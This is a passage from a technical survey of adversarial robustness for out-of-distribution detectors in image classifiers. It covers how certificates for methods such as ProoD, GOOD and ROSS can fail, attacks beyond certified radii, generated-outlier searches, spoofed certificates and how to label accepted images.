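so an image whose median is above t gets a bonus for stability.

Stoica and colleagues list only experimental claims for ROSS and describe its protection as "empirical resistance". They use PGD to raise the scores of OOD images and lower those of in-distribution images, and report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods. They attribute the robustness partly to ROSS computing its score without gradients, but an attacker can still compute them. The median is the score of one noisy copy, or the midpoint between the scores of two, so the attacker can follow its gradient and average over fresh noise at each step.

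Median smoothing can come with a certificate. If an adversary moves an image by a Euclidean distance r, the new median cannot exceed the Φ(r/σ) percentile of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. For r = σ, that is the 84th percentile. This guarantee would cover the median m, but in practice it would be probabilistic because a detector can only sample the noise. It would not cover the stability bonus, which grows without limit as v shrinks. Suppose t = 0.8, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.01. If an adversary reduces v from 0.05 to 0.001 without changing the median, the ROSS score rises from 0.92 to 1.9. A certificate for ROSS would therefore also need a lower bound on v.

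### How a certificate can fail

Bitterwolf, Meinke, Franco and their colleagues report no image that scored above its certified bound within the stated region. For ProoD, this is good evidence that the certificates are sound, because the attacks came so close to the bounds that a small error would probably have shown up. The evidence is weaker for GOOD₈₀, where a bound could be several points too optimistic without any attack reaching it.

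Two published results still show a guaranteed AUROC above the AUROC under attack, which is impossible if the bound is valid. For the CIFAR-100 discriminator on smooth noise, at a larger radius of 8/255, Meinke and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 20.9% and an adversarial AUROC of 20.8%. Rounding cannot reverse the order of two numbers, so the cause must be a small numerical error, a slight difference between the two evaluations or a misprint. Franco and colleagues list a guaranteed AUROC of 97.63% for a retrained ATOM network, but only 62.79% under attack at the same radius. ATOM has no certificate of this kind, and another of their tables correctly lists a guarantee of 0% for the released ATOM network. The 97.63% is therefore an error in the code or the table. Neither case shows that a proof is wrong, which would require an image whose score exceeds its bound.

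Mistakes in the code are the most obvious danger. In the example with two pixel values, if a programmer used the upper limits in both terms of the formula for the lower limit, the lower limit of h₂ would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the "certified" maximum of g would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An attack that moved x₁ to 0.6 and x₂ to 0.3 would get a true output of 0.5 and expose the mistake. A programmer could also get the units wrong, because many networks rescale pixel values before the first layer, for example by dividing them by 0.25. Applying the radius of 0.01 after this step would certify changes of only 0.0025 to the original image.

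Rounding can also break a guarantee whose proof is correct, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their results. One layer of ProoD's CIFAR discriminator adds up 16,384 products. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in such a sum could in the worst case reach about a thousandth of the sum of the terms' absolute values, though it is usually far smaller. An image might then score slightly above its computed bound. This would hardly change an AUROC, but an adversary could exploit it if the threshold lay between the bound and the score. Rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down would prevent this. None of the three groups describes an attack aimed at rounding errors.

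Certificates based on smoothing are also subject to sampling error. If each image's certificate has a failure probability of at most 0.001, the expected number of failures among 1,000 images is at most one. If 6,000 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the top label, the true share could plausibly be between 0.585 and 0.615. A certificate that a classifier will keep its label has to use the low end, but an upper limit on an OOD score has to use the high end. The deployed detector also relies on a sample. With 100 noisy copies, a share of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so an image whose exact average is safely below the threshold can still pass by chance, and an adversary who can submit it repeatedly gets more chances.

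## Searches beyond the guaranteed region

Each of ProoD's certificates covers changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value around a single OOD image, so even a correct certificate leaves most possible images uncovered. An adversary can get outside the certified region by rotating the image, shifting its colours or submitting a different image.

### Larger radii

The simplest way to test a detector beyond its guaranteed region is to recompute the bound for a larger one. Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD and retrained the GOOD networks at a radius of 0.01, then recomputed the bounds and reran their attacks at 8/255, about three times that radius. Each cell gives the AUROC at 0.01 and then at 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

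| OOD images | ProoD, guaranteed | ProoD, under attack | GOOD₈₀, guaranteed | GOOD₈₀, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.1% → 39.2% | 46.8% → 41.0% | 47.1% → 37.5% | 57.1% → 51.6% |
| House numbers | 53.3% → 46.9% | 54.1% → 50.8% | 43.4% → 38.6% | 76.8% → 74.3% |
| Classrooms | 58.3% → 50.2% | 59.7% → 52.7% | 70.6% → 57.6% | 93.6% → 90.2% |
| Smooth noise | 38.2% → 30.4% | 38.8% → 30.6% | 72.9% → 61.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |

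None of these drops violates the original guarantee. For example, the small network used to explain IBP computes g = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). For an image at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.4 and a radius of 0.1, IBP proves that g is at most 0.7, and the true maximum is 0.5. At a radius of 0.3, IBP proves a weaker bound of 1.5, and the true maximum is 1.1. The image that scores 1.1 has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.1, which is outside the region covered by the bound of 0.7, so that bound still holds.

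In this example the guarantee weakens for two reasons. The larger region contains higher-scoring images, and the bound is looser, with its gap to the true maximum growing from 0.2 to 0.4. For ProoD on CIFAR-100 images, the first reason accounts for most of the loss, since the guarantee fell by 6.9 points and the figure under attack fell by 5.8.

Meinke and colleagues think the CIFAR-10 guarantees hold up surprisingly well, and the guarantees do hold up well compared with ATOM and ACET networks trained at the same radius, which all fell below 10% under attack at 8/255. The loss is greater on the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, where ProoD's guaranteed AUROC fell from 57.5% to 42.8% for flowers and from 52.7% to 31.6% for smooth noise. ProoD's discriminator alone also loses more than the complete detector. Its guarantee on CIFAR-100 images fell from 57.1% to 44.1%, which is still higher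 than the complete detector's.

### Far from all data

A much larger step leads away from every image, real or altered. Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks become extremely confident there. These networks divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α therefore leads, after finitely many crossings, into a region that extends to infinity. From there on,

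f_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest slope v_k · x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. With three classes whose slopes are 1, 0.5 and 0 and no constants, the confidence is 51% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no region gives two classes the same v_k. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, and a random direction has zero probability of being one. Temperature scaling does not help. In the example, a temperature of 1000 only means that α must be 1000 times as large to reach the same confidence.

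Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 45.3 after ACET training. ACET raised the median from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. So ACET usually pushes the overconfident region further out, but doesn't remove it.

Multiplying noise by eight pushes most of its values above 1, the maximum for an image. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, but the construction can still lead to valid ones. When they clipped the multiplied noise to the range from 0 to 1, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images, and the ACET network on 3.4%. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values become exactly 1, so the images are bright, with scattered coloured specks.

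The design of ProoD's discriminator prevents this kind of overconfidence. Its last layer has only negative weights, and that layer's inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. Far out along a ray βx, those outputs have the form β · Ux + c, with U and c fixed. No entry of Ux can be negative, since that unit's output would eventually fall below zero. If at least one entry is positive, its negative weight drives the discriminator's logit towards minus infinity. The probability d that the input is in-distribution then tends to 0, so the confidence, which is at most ((K − 1)/K) · d + 1/K, tends to 1/K.

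Suppose the logit along a ray is 5 − 0.2β. With ten classes, the confidence is at most 55% at β = 25 and practically 10% at β = 100.

The theorem requires Ux to be nonzero. If Ux is zero, every unit in the last hidden layer stays constant along the ray, so d also stays constant, possibly at a high value. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions. They placed random starting points on a sphere of radius 100 and took 20,000 gradient steps along the sphere to raise the discriminator's logit. They then moved out to a radius of 1000 and took another 20,000 steps. They followed 100 of the resulting directions, and the highest d among them fell to 0 as the distance grew. However, 100 attempts in a space of 3,072 dimensions cannot prove that there is no direction along which d stays high.

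The same search was impossible on GOOD. In every distant region examined, all the inputs to the last hidden layer's ReLUs were negative, so the layer's output was zero, the logits were constant, and the gradient was exactly zero. Constant logits also explain how GOOD can escape the theorem about ReLU networks. They make every v_k zero, so the classes share the same v_k and the theorem's condition fails.

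In a simpler test, Meinke and colleagues started from CIFAR-100 images and moved away in random directions. Only GOOD and ProoD ended with low confidence, while the other networks' confidence approached 100%. For GOOD, this result covers only the directions they tried, and nothing rules out its confidence rising in another. A better-adapted search, which they do not describe, could try to raise the input to one of the inactive ReLUs and check whether the unit ever switches on. That input can change even when the output doesn't.

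This has little bearing on someone who submits image files. The longest CIFAR-10 image, as a vector of pixel values, is all white and has length √3072, or about 55, so even the smaller sphere in the search contains no valid image. ProoD's theorem describes a limit and does not bound the confidence at any particular distance, so it gives no protection within the valid range.

### Searching among generated outliers

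Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, stayed within the valid range but dropped the limit on how much each pixel may change. An earlier version of this work appeared in 2021 as *Adversarial Distributions Against Out-of-Distribution Detectors*. In place of the limit, they use a generator g, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and search for the z whose image gets the highest detector score. They tried three kinds of generator:

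- Affine: five numbers rotate a given OOD image by up to 45 degrees, shift it by up to 10 pixels in each direction, rescale it and slant it.
- Colour: four numbers change the image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- GAN: StyleGAN2, a network trained on the OOD images, turns 64 numbers into a new house number or a new face.

The score has many local peaks, so the search sometimes accepts a change that lowers it. At each step it changes z slightly at random. It accepts the change if the score rises, and if the score drops by Δ, it accepts with probability e^(−Δ), where Δ is measured in standard deviations of the in-distribution scores. It therefore accepts a change that lowers the score by one standard deviation 37% of the time, and by three standard deviations 5% of the time. In the long run it visits each z with a frequency proportional to e^(s(g(z))), which is the "adversarial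 distribution" of the earlier title. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches of 2,000 steps each and kept the highest-scoring image from each one.

The method uses no gradients. Where the score is flat, the change in score Δ is zero and the search accepts every step, so it keeps moving and may leave the flat region. PGD would stop there because the gradient is zero.

Yoon and colleagues report results for 14 detectors, all with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Three were already known to accept images of house numbers, and the other eleven had AUROCs above 93% on unaltered ones. The table gives some of the results for house numbers. CSI is a detector based on distances between features that a network learned without labels.

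| Detector | No alteration | Radius 0.01 | Affine | Colour | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₈₀ | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 42.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

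GOOD₈₀ is the only certified detector in the table, and it did worse than plain outlier exposure in all three generated spaces. Its certificate doesn't cover these spaces, because it only applies when each pixel value changes by at most 0.01, and shifting a picture by one pixel can turn a dark value into a bright one. CSI did best on house numbers, probably because its training already used similar transformations, but it fell to 48.4% on generated faces.

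The column for a radius of 0.01 is much less reliable than the others. It comes from a gradient-free search over all 3,072 pixel values, which Yoon and colleagues acknowledge should be weaker than an attack with gradients. ATOM kept 99.2% under this search, but Meinke and colleagues brought the released ATOM network down to 8.6% on house numbers at the same radius. For outlier exposure, the two figures are 56.6% and 0.4%. Yoon and colleagues conclude from this column that adversarial training protects against small pixel changes, but that conclusion does not hold, at least for ATOM.

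For GOOD₈₀, 1,609 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images outscored the highest-scoring generated house number, so a threshold strict enough to reject that house number would also reject about 84% of the test images. The count was 1,522 for ATOM and 6,866 for CSI. It was 0 for CEDA, because the search found a house number that outscored every test image. Part of GOOD₈₀'s weakness existed before the search, since only 2,141 test images outscored the highest-scoring unaltered house number.

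This is the single-worst-image standard that Meinke and colleagues had decided against. It also complicates the GAN column in the table, which depends partly on how hard each detector is to search. All 5,000 searches explore the same space, so if each one succeeded completely, they would all return the same image. GOOD₈₀'s AUROC would then be at most 16.1% (the share of in-distribution images that outscore that image), not 51.5%.

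In one case, the search clearly fell short: for SNGP, a classifier designed to be less certain far from its training data, it found no image as damaging as the worst real face in an ordinary test set. Eight CIFAR-10 images outscored that real face, while about 13 outscored the best generated one.

The Mahalanobis detector tended to wrongly accept pink and cyan pictures. GOOD, ACET, CEDA and outlier exposure are all classifiers with the same kind of score, and images that got past one often got past the others. Outlier exposure and CSI, which work very differently, each rejected the other's worst cases. Running both would stop those images, but an adversary who knew about the pair could search for images that pass both.

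### Attacks that start from noise

A search can also start from noise. Hein and colleagues used PGD to raise the network's confidence on smoothed noise within a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, CEDA separated the unaltered noise perfectly, but its AUROC under this attack was 3.2%, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary network and 99.9% for ACET.

ACET's figure needs the same caution as ATOM's original figures, since the network had trained against the same kind of PGD. The MNIST results add to the doubt, because CEDA kept an AUROC of 99.8% without any adversarial training, and Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that attacks on MNIST networks at this radius often got stuck in flat regions.

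Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, include attacks of this type under the name "distal adversarial examples". Their method, CCAT, trains only on small changes to in-distribution images, and it teaches the network to become less confident as the change grows. For a change δ, the network should give the correct class a weight of λ and spread the rest evenly over all classes, where

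λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ

and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel value. They illustrate the method with ρ = 10. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is then 41% when the change is a tenth of the radius, and 10.1% when it is half the radius.

CCAT relies on the idea that an even spread of probability across classes is easier to extend to unfamiliar inputs than a confident prediction. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be highly confident up to the edge of the region and does not constrain it beyond that. A CCAT network already reaches an even spread well inside the edge, and nothing in its training pushes it away from that spread further out.

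Stutz and colleagues report that this robustness extends to larger changes, to other measures of distance and to attacks that start from noise. They set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified images, and their attacks directly maximised the confidence the detector relies on. For each measure of distance they ran seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept the worst result per image. These tests are far more thorough than those behind most uncertified detectors, but the evidence still comes from attacks alone. Because CCAT changes the training and not the architecture, a ReLU network trained this way should also become overconfident far enough from the data.

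### Spoofed certificates

An attack that leaves the guaranteed region can also make a classifier certify a wrong label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that a certified classifier mislabelled them and still issued strong certificates. Such a certificate guarantees that every image within some distance gets the same label, but not that the label is correct. If an adversary changes an image by more than the certified distance and moves it far inside the region of a wrong class, the neighbouring images all get the same wrong label, so the certificate is valid.

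The changes have to be large without looking unnatural. Their method, the Shadow Attack, maximises

L − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ)

where L rewards a confident wrong label. The other terms penalise a change in the overall colour, differences between neighbouring pixels, and differences between the red, green and blue parts of the change. The result resembles soft shadows across the picture. Against randomised smoothing, L is an average over 400 noisy copies, because the certificate depends on how many copies agree. One picture of a black swan came back with the label "hook" and a large certified radius.

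The least restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image that the classifier labeled. The table compares average certified radii, in Euclidean distance.

| Data | Noise level σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
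| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. They stress that the certificates remain technically correct. *Et Tu Certifications* also notes that adversarial images can be certified, and uses the certificates to attack the classifier.

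The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses the certified radius to guide its search, because the certificate rules out a wrong label within that radius. It found smaller harmful changes than comparable attacks did, and found them more often.

Spoofing does not carry over directly to GOOD or ProoD, because they instead certify an upper limit on the confidence around an image. If an adversary gets an image accepted, its confidence is above the threshold, so the upper limit must be too. The accepted image therefore has no falsely reassuring certificate.

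Suppose a detector certified a lower limit on confidence, marking an image as safely in-distribution whenever every image within some distance also passed the threshold. An adversary could get an OOD image marked this way by pushing it far enough into the accepted region. The reverse attack is possible even with upper limits. Someone could alter a dog photograph until the upper limit for its whole neighbourhood fell below the threshold, and the detector would reject a real dog with a valid certificate of low confidence. Neither GOOD nor ProoD is claimed to resist changes to in-distribution images, and Ghiasi and colleagues attacked only classifiers.

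### When an altered image stops being out-of-distribution

With no limit on the changes, an adversary can replace the chimpanzee with a photograph of a dog. The detector is right to accept that photograph, so this should not count as a successful attack.

The problem begins well before the changes are unlimited. At a radius of 0.5, the regions around any two images both contain the uniform grey image. This is harmless if the adversary alters only OOD images, because a detector can reject the grey image. But at a radius of 0.6, the region around every image contains all pictures whose values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. That includes every dog photograph at a fifth of its normal contrast, which is pale but probably still recognisable. To have certified low confidence over that whole region, the detector would have to reject these photographs as well.

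Even within smaller radii, an altered noise image can come to resemble an in-distribution class. Raising every value of a uniform noise image by 0.3 inside the outline of a dog, and lowering every value outside it by 0.3, gives an average brightness of about 0.75 inside and 0.25 outside. People could reasonably disagree about whether the resulting grainy silhouette belongs to the class "dog". Hein and colleagues judged this kind of overlap negligible for noise, and the altered noise images they show contain no such shapes. However, their attack could have produced one, so someone has to inspect the images it generates.

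GOOD's guarantee on letters is very weak, but this may be partly unavoidable, because a handwritten letter O can look the same as a zero even without an attack.

Stutz and colleagues describe the same conflict in training. Suppose there are only two inputs, exactly one radius apart, with different labels. Ordinary adversarial training trains the model to predict both labels at both points, so at best the model gets the rarer input wrong. If that input makes up 30% of the data, the error is 30%. CCAT can reach zero error because it trains the model towards low confidence at the edge of each region rather than towards a contradictory label.

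Yoon and colleagues deal with the labelling problem by restricting the search space. Rotating an image of a house number doesn't turn it into a truck, and a generator trained only on house numbers is unlikely to produce one. The generator sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic picture, and they kept those images because they were clearly not in-distribution. That is a fair reason to count them as outliers, but including them weakens the claim that the search covers only plausible outliers.

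An unrestricted test therefore has to check the content of each accepted image before counting it as a failure. People should do this without seeing the detector's score, and should count ambiguous images separately. If a search returns 100 accepted images and the labellers find that 30 show a dog, which the detector should accept, and 10 are unclear, the detector has failed on between 60 and 70 of them. Using another classifier to label the images would be risky, because similar classifiers often accept the same outliers.

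The test also has to check that the images have valid pixel values, and it should report each image's distance from its starting image. If the detector accepts an outlier beyond the certified radius, the detector has failed, but this doesn't refute its certificate. Only an image inside the certified region with a score above the bound would do that, and it could show anything, because the bound applies to every image in the region.
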